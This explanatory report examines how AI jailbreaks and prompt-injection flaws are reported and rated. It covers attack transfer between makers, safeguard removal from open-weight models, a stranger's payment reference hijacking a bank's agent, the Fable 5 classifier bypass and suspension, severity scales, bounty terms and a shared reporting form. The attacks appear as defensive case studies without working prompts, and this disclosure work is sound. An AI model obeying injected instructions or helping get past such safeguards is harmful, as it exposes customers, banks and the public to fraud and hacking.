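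Google is probably right that the general weakness will take a long time to remove, if anyone ever removes it. But makers can block a reported attack and its close variants much sooner, so they still have good reason to want reports. In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), AISI and the NCSC explored how far software practice could apply to AI. They thought rewards for reporting jailbreaks could be a useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

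An incomplete fix changes how much a finder can safely publish afterwards. In the earlier illustration, full publication was best only if more than about 77% of the banks it reached could protect themselves, and a fix that 90% of them installed exceeded that threshold. If the fix removes only four-fifths of the danger, the effective share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the members-only warning is better again. Even after a maker says it has fixed a jailbreak, the finder has reason to keep the exact wording private, because a variation on it may still work.

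### Copying an attack

Many software exploits take some skill to use, because the attacker has to adapt code to each target. But an attack on a language model may be a paragraph of text, which even the least capable attackers can reuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training its members in jailbreaking.

Some harmful uses are harder to copy. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that the effort rises steeply if the attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each one. It therefore worries less about jailbreaks for a single task than about universal ones. The distinction is reasonable for hacking, but a fraudster may need only one action from a bank's AI agent.

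The exact text is also of limited use to defenders. The model's maker can use it for testing and retraining. A bank might try to block that wording, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

### Transfer between makers

A bug in one company's code normally affects only products that contain that code, but an attack on one company's AI model can also work on rival companies' models. Andy Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15–50% of attacks transferred to other models in public tests run by the security firm Gray Swan.

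Suppose the payment-reference attack works on one maker's model, and four other makers also supply banks. If each of the other four models independently had a 15% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 94%. The chances probably aren't independent, since makers train their models in similar ways, but a finder would be unwise to assume that only the first maker's model is vulnerable.

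If a researcher reports an AI flaw only to the maker of the model where she found it, the maker's announcement of a fix may prompt attackers to try the same attack on rival models, whose makers have had no warning. Telling all the makers privately first is safer, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the confidentiality agreements in some reporting programmes leave it unclear whether she is allowed to.

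Even when a particular attack doesn't transfer, other makers' models may have the same general weakness. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a public competition in indirect prompt injection. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and no model resisted them all (Dziemian, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 2026). But the risk varies widely by model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A general warning is relevant to every bank with an agent, but some banks need to act much faster than others.

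### Released weights

Some makers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. They can later release a safer version but can't alter or recall the copies people already have. AISI says that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that users can switch off any monitoring. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes tests by the London organisation Tech against Terrorism, which found that people could strip the safety measures from leading models within three days. All 13 altered copies it tested failed.

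Waiting for a patch before disclosing a flaw makes little sense if no patch can reach the copies in use. Disclosing a jailbreak of an open model may make little difference, because attackers can remove the safeguards anyway. But prompt injection harms the people and firms relying on the model. An early warning is valuable to a bank that runs an open model, because the bank can restrict or replace it, but the maker may not know which banks downloaded it.

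Makers have more options before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective for open protein models, but that users might undo the protection by training the models further. Reporting a flaw to the maker before the weights are public may therefore do far more good than reporting it a week later.

### Reproducing a reported flaw

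Many software exploits work every time on a given version of a program. A language model can give different replies to the same message, so a report of a flaw in one has to include a success rate. Suppose the payment-reference message works on 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A supplier who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and may reject the report in good faith. A thief who tries it 200 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

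An attack's success rate also depends on the circumstances. Anthropic published success rates for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 that ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on where the model was used, VentureBeat reported in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests by Cisco, a maker of network equipment, in which turning on one setting roughly halved the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88%. Cisco also compared single messages with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% on single messages to 73% in conversations, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages and best of all 15 models in conversations. A bank choosing between suppliers could reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

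Cattell and colleagues add that users often can't see which version of an online model they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem after it is fixed. Under a draft scheme covered in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), a flaw's severity rating can change even if the model doesn't, because the rating depends partly on what other models can do. A finder should therefore record the date, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes, and ideally have someone independent repeat the test before the maker changes anything. A warning to banks needs to include the same information, because otherwise a bank that tries the attack three times without success may wrongly decide that it is safe.

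### Limiting what a model can reach

A bank that builds its agent on another company's model usually can't fix the model, but it can limit the damage. David C recommends using ordinary code, outside the model, to restrict what the system can do. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who sends a customer a payment has no right to move the customer's money, so an agent reading the stranger's payment reference shouldn't be able to move it either. The bank can also log failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

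None of this requires knowing the thief's exact message, so an early warning that leaves it out can give much of the protection that a patch gives ordinary software. The agent becomes less convenient, however, because customers may have to approve payments themselves. If the remaining risk is more than the bank can tolerate, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

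## How is the severity of an AI jailbreak judged?

The severity of a jailbreak depends mainly on what it lets attackers do that they couldn't already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily other people can find and use it. Severity determines how urgently the maker has to respond and how many others should be warned. A private report to the maker is probably enough for a jailbreak that only gets a model to explain a well-known bug, but if a jailbreak lets novices break into payment systems, someone should perhaps call every bank the same day. Makers, finders and governments may judge the same jailbreak very differently. In June 2026, such a disagreement took one of the world's most capable AI models offline for 19 days.

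### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems under Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which were smaller AI systems that watched conversations and blocked dangerous requests about hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers were also set to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

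Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of these safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Amazon called government officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown that shut down Anthropic’s most* (2026).

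It is less clear whether Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure would require. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users" after US government* says it reportedly did. Miami Herald (2026) says Amazon engineers gave the report to the Commerce Department on 12 June. It is also unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. Amazon said it doesn't discuss such conversations.

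On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

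The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier aimed at the reported technique.

### What each side claimed

Most of the government's public case comes from unnamed officials and a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. In the post, which Nolan summarises, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks denied any connection with an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never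 raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic replied that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. In its 12 June statement, it said the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had given the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and said that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

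The officials seem to have judged how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic judged what this particular bypass had released. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none exceeded the bar set by Mythos. On the officials' view, a bypass found within days of release is a bad sign even if it leads only to minor bugs. Anthropic gives this view some support by describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

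Anthropic is the only source for several important facts, including the comparison with other models, the claim that the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the report that government testers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The only sources for the 90-minute deadline are people close to the company. Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak has some outside support. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests also found none, and it estimated that finding one for Fable 5 with its basic methods would cost more than $14,200. But it published that figure in late July, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

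Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and runs a security company. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour in the report was ordinary defensive work and that any attempt to remove it would make the model worse for defenders. Her prediction was at least partly right, since Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

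On 14 June security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that it also asked for a new process for assessing AI risk. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signatories. The letter is good evidence that defenders relied on these models, but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris, who signed it, said her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report.

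### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to rank software flaws. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

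| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many different attacks |
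| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

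Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a free logging component that a great many programs contain. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it just before then, when no other tool could, attackers would have gained an expert-level discovery with severe consequences, which scores 4, the maximum, for capability gain. If a jailbroken model finds it today, attackers gain nothing, because every scanner already detects it. Capability gain is then 0, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both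 cases.

The same rule would put Amazon's finding at or near CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. But the comparisons Anthropic published cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tested the technique on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. If weaker models find the same vulnerabilities, then those vulnerabilities were easy to find, but the technique might still get Fable 5 to find harder ones. Someone would have to try it on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find to know whether it does.

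### Problems with the scale

Adding up the scores can hide the most dangerous cases. Suppose a technique produces expert-level attacks but works on only one vulnerability, takes great skill to use, and is known only to one discreet researcher. It scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, the same total as a slightly useful trick that scores 1 on every axis. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that limited jailbreaks can still be dangerous in high-risk fields. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by letting graders raise the level when a single result is serious enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The rating then depends on the grader's judgment, which the scale was supposed to make more consistent.

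A jailbreak's score also falls, sometimes quickly, as other tools improve. In September 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, could automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos. Anthropic's own tests had similar results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In one test, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56. A jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking ability would have helped attackers a great deal in June, but by October it would have helped much less for anyone who could run GLM-5.3, which takes a lot of computing power to run well.

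The lower score is reasonable for a maker deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing this one would now take less away from attackers. But it could mislead a bank. Attackers have gained another powerful tool, so the bank is in more danger than before, even though the ratings of individual jailbreaks are going down.

Severity is also harder to judge when several makers' models share a weakness. Suppose attackers can jailbreak five companies' models into writing the same harmful program, and no other tool can write it. If each company compares its own model with the other four, each can conclude that its jailbreak gives attackers nothing new and leave it unfixed. If all five fixed it, attackers could no longer produce the program this way. Makers could avoid this problem by comparing their jailbroken model only with models that have not been jailbroken, which is how Anthropic says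 it made its first comparison in the Fable case.

A jailbreak technique scores zero on discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it secret and the maximum if she publishes it. A sector-wide warning that revealed the method would therefore raise the jailbreak's severity score. That seems right as a guide to urgency, but the maker may give a lower rating, and perhaps less attention, to a report from a finder who responsibly kept the method secret than to the same discovery on a public forum.

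The companies behind the scale also have an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, several of which sell models that would be graded on it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accused Anthropic of trying to write rules for the whole industry, although it agreed, on what it called very limited knowledge, that Amazon's finding was minor. The scale also favours the argument Anthropic had made in its defence three weeks earlier. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Shevlane and Dafoe had already proposed in 2020, before Fable 5, asking what attackers could get anyway. But because capability gain can determine the whole rating, someone other than the company selling the model should also measure it.

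### Revisions and alternatives

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware called Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes, which it groups into severity and likelihood. It treats capability gain as the most important axis. It says a zero means that ordinary security practices should deal with the jailbreak, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

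On the capability axis, the top score of 3 means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards, while a 0 means that it does no better than existing tools. As Tom's Hardware summarises them, both descriptions could fit the same jailbreak once a freely available model matches the jailbroken one. The Forum may still clarify this. It invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the framework in the meantime. It also planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Anthropic already uses its own scale to rate reports in its reward programme for cyber jailbreaks, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026).

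0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, uses a different approach. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of makers affected, and M is the share of models affected. R is the share of harmful subjects to which a user can adapt the technique, and F is the average quality of the forbidden answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five makers and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%, so it scores 6.95. If it affected only one maker and two models, the score would fall to 5.2.

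The formula does not account for what attackers could do with other tools, so it is a poor measure of how much new danger a jailbreak creates. It is more useful for deciding whom to warn, because a high V means several makers need to know. A finder could sensibly use both methods, judging urgency by capability gain and choosing recipients by 0DIN's measure.

Neither method measures what the jailbroken model can reach, which a bank needs to know. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. A jailbreak that might embarrass the bank by making a simple chatbot produce forbidden text could cost it money if used on an agent that can make transfers. Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, and the company treats fraud and scams without a hacking element as outside the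 scope of its cyber classifiers. A jailbreak that works very well for drafting scam e-mails to the bank's customers could therefore have no CJS rating.

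## Who receives reports of AI flaws, and who passes them on?

Reports of AI flaws usually go to the maker of the model the finder was testing, and they often go no further. Coordinators such as CERT/CC could pass the reports on to other makers, but many AI researchers don't know about these coordinators. A finder who wants every affected maker to hear of a flaw generally has to tell each one herself, and some makers' contracts may forbid that.

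Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). She wants all four companies to block it before criminals discover it. She first has to find out whether each company accepts jailbreak reports and, if so, where to send them.

### Finding a channel

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI makers, security coordinators and organisations that keep databases of AI failures. The researchers also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Many people who look for AI flaws were unaware of the existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They also knew less about coordinators than software security experts did.

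AI makers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and the addresses change. In 2024 Anthropic took reports of safety problems at a general user-safety address, but by May 2026 it gave a different address for jailbreaks. It has also closed its older disclosure programme, apparently the one in Longpre and colleagues' comparison, and now sends visitors to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

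Once the researcher has found the channels, she has to check which accept her jailbreak. The table shows the situation in mid-2026. It is based on the rules Anthropic and OpenAI publish and, for the other makers, on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. Some channels require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Who can report, and on what terms |
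|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Those that unlock hacking abilities in Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal ones that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA; pays up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal ones that reveal information on biological threats | Anyone |
| Anthropic, general bug bounty | None; it refers finders to an e-mail address | Anyone |
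| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal ones that defeat its biosafety test | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA; pays $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix | Researchers, through the platform Bugcrowd |
| Google | None; it relies on feedback buttons in its products | Any user |
| SpaceXAI | None in its bounty; it refers finders to an e-mail address | Anyone |
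| Meta | None | – |

Anthropic or OpenAI may pay a researcher for a jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon. But a jailbreak that only makes models write convincing scam e-mails to bank customers fits none of Anthropic's specialised channels, so she can only report it to the company by e-mail.

OpenAI might consider the scam jailbreak under its safety bounty, but the condition about a specific fix is hard for a jailbreak to meet. In 2024 OpenAI gave this reason for excluding jailbreaks altogether. In its Bugcrowd rules, it wrote that model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked finders to use a separate form, so that researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Google's reason is similar. But OpenAI now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology, so it evidently finds some reports useful even without a complete fix.

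AI makers would probably respond better to a report of the payment-reference weakness than to one of the scam jailbreak, because they treat prompt injection more like an ordinary security problem. Google's programme, for example, covers some prompt attacks but directs reports about forbidden content elsewhere. Someone who finds a flaw of both kinds may have to send the same company two separate reports.

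The UK's NCSC and AISI include a clear scope among their recommended principles for programmes that take reports of safeguard bypasses, their term for jailbreaks and similar methods. Professional Security notes that the principles draw partly on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. Competitors there knew exactly what counted as a success, which is often unclear to an outsider reading several makers' rules.

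### Submission and triage

The forms vary widely. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields when Longpre and colleagues examined it, while the form for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Most reporting systems asked only for the model's name, or left the finder to add the rest in her own words. To reproduce a flaw, a maker also needs to know the model's version and whether the finder used the maker's website, its programming interface or another firm's product. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the flaw was already public, which recipients said was critical for deciding what to handle first.

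Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A finder may spend weeks on a difficult jailbreak, so the time spent on forms probably doesn't explain by itself why people report to only one company. But much of the extra day is unpaid work, and it comes after the finder has told the company she knows best.

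Someone at each company then has to triage the report, deciding whether it is genuine and how urgent it is. The NCSC and AISI warned that this could be expensive, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They advised makers to look for and deal with weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders to report more. They also wanted each report to have a unique identifier and be easy to reproduce. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in wording could flood a system. A maker that can't recognise duplicates may take a long time to reach an important report.

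Some reports seem to get no human attention. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons. They could mark a response as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. These are only a few attempts by two critics of the system. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling them, but a finder who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish.

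Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to the silence. If a company acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak and someone later uses it to hurt people, victims could cite the acknowledgement as evidence of negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting AI makers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This shows that makers worry about liability, but not that the worry leads them to ignore reports. Ignoring a report could also look worse in court than fixing the problem.

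Even finders with good contacts have limited influence over what happens after they report a flaw. In FAR.AI's experience, makers listen to findings but dispute how severe they are, set their own timetable for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act.

### Confidentiality agreements

The biology bounties have the strictest terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, since replaced by an ongoing private programme, required participants to keep every prompt, response, finding and communication under an NDA. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose the test questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

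Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish anything participants submit. If the researcher reports her jailbreak through this bounty, Anthropic can warn OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI about it, but she apparently can't warn them without Anthropic's consent.

Makers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A jailbreak published before a fix could help someone extract instructions for a weapon, and nobody can take those instructions back. The test questions show which information the maker considers most dangerous, and details of the safeguards help attackers get around them. A variation on an old jailbreak may also still work. Anthropic has argued that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well, and a company that pays for a jailbreak naturally wants to keep it secret.

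Critics object mainly to how much the nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) cover and how long they last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think they do more to protect makers' reputations than to protect the public. Governments and customers can't learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly makers repair them. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, asked why anyone would sign an NDA for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". The terms may also put off the people best able to help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News commenter who had relevant skills but said signing an NDA was a lot to ask, though a few such comments can't show how many capable testers stay away.

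Both sides could get most of what they want if the agreements treated the method separately from the fact that it worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let makers keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected makers without asking permission. This would protect the details most useful to attackers. Some risk would remain, because even a general description can help a skilled attacker work out where to look, but the present agreements also keep secret a lot of information that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

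Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, launched after the Fable 5 suspension, comes close to this. It runs on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected AI developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the programme in August as unpaid, although the security blog El lado del mal calls it a bug bounty.

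They attribute the difference between Anthropic's cyber and biology programmes to outside pressure, because the government's action had given the company an urgent reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The timing supports this explanation, but the two fields also differ in ways that could justify different rules. In software security, as Anthropic argues in its post announcing the programme, defenders gain more from published vulnerabilities than attackers do, because they learn what to fix. Defenders can't patch people against a pathogen. This is a reasonable case for keeping biological jailbreaks from the public for longer, but it doesn't justify stopping a finder from telling another maker whose model has the same weakness.

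Anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats to Anthropic through a form linked from its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). In Anthropic's case, then, Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they say that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. However, Anthropic doesn't promise a reply on that page or say when the finder may publish.

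Confidentiality terms can bind the firms that use AI as well as the people who test it. The bank JPMorgan, for example, is a partner in Project Glasswing. During a May 2026 dispute over the project's disclosure rules, US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). A bank that finds a serious weakness in software used across the industry may be the first to know that other banks are exposed, so silencing it by contract could do more harm than silencing an individual finder.

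### Legal protection for testers

Looking for jailbreaks can break an AI developer's rules, because usage policies forbid many of the outputs testers try to produce. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, add that terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering and automatic data collection. Read broadly, those terms could rule out a lot of ordinary testing. For instance, a researcher may need a program that sends the same message hundreds of times to measure how often a jailbreak works.

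Some AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Anthropic's general bug bounty rules include one. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if testers follow the rules, but it alone decides whether they qualify. Jailbreaks are outside this bounty's scope, so the promise may not cover people who look for them.

Longpre and Appel propose a stronger promise that a maker would not take legal action without evidence that the tester had broken the maker's published rules. They also want safe harbours to accompany reporting programmes that accept safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities, which would extend coverage to jailbreaks.

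A model's maker cannot make promises on behalf of other companies. If the researcher tries the payment-reference attack on a bank's live agent, the bank could still take action against her even if the maker welcomes the report. She would be safer testing a copy of the agent or asking the bank first. Legislation gives researchers only partial protection. Longpre and colleagues mention exemptions that the US Copyright Office has made to a law against breaking digital locks, but these give only limited room for research on protected systems.

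Some evidence of AI flaws is illegal to possess, no matter what the AI's maker promises. For example, a flaw in an image generator may cause it to produce child sexual abuse material, and a person who saves a sample or attaches it to a report may be committing a crime. Few of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance on this.

A finder who fears legal trouble might prefer to report anonymously, but only 3 of the 12 systems allowed it. Anonymity makes it harder to ask the finder how to reproduce the flaw, agree on a publication date with them, or pay them.

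### Notifying other makers

The researcher would save a lot of trouble if the first maker she told informed the other three. Eight of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two, had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that makers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could well have the same flaw.

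AI companies have commercial reasons not to tell rivals about flaws they find. A company that warns a rival admits that its own safeguards failed and helps the rival fix its product. If it stays quiet, it can repair its own model and look safer by comparison. But it also benefits when rivals warn it, so each company could be better off if all of them agreed to share reports.

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement of this kind. Its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can use it to exchange information about jailbreaks and other threats. In principle, the researcher could tell one of the three and reach them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, since outsiders can't currently tell. They don't name SpaceXAI as a member, so she would be wise to contact that company directly in any case. An exchange between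 makers also wouldn't necessarily warn the banks that use their models.

A coordinator can reach more AI makers because it doesn't compete with them. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's product, but it has lacked reports about AI. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Carnegie Mellon institute that includes CERT/CC, said that a person who spots a problem in one model isn't "looking across all the vendors" that might share it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports her view that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported.

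### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues used their comparison to design FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website for reporting flaws in any maker's AI system. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the finder answers yes to the last question, the report stops and the site directs them to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next, so a finder reporting a harmless error doesn't have to describe an attacker. Six fields are required, and finders can fill in up to 30.

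The site then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. Based on what the finder entered, the site suggests recipients, including makers, coordinators, government agencies and databases of AI incidents. She chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it herself. The researcher would describe the jailbreak once, select the four makers and perhaps add CERT/CC.

CERT/CC receives reports through VINCE, its system for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities. Its staff and a specialist AI team at the same institute review each report. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the makers of the affected models and with firms that build products on them, which could include companies the researcher had never heard of. CERT/CC can then publish a note about the flaw and assign it a CVE identifier. For a pure jailbreak, a note seems more likely than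 an identifier. OpenAI, which can assign CVE identifiers for its own products, does not assign them to jailbreaks.

When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, they called it a demo and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face and several makers had helped with the design, but helping to design a form is a smaller commitment than answering the reports submitted through it. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many reports the site has handled or how many led to a fix. Longpre and colleagues list the effect on reporting rates and speed as a subject for future research.

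Their evidence for the design is therefore mostly the comparison and the consultation, and both have limits. The team examined most of the forms in 2025, and some have changed since. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and included 14 academics but only three people from bounty platforms. In the user tests, security researchers filed reports about real flaws they had already found, which is a good way to find confusing questions but can't show whether people who currently report nothing would start.

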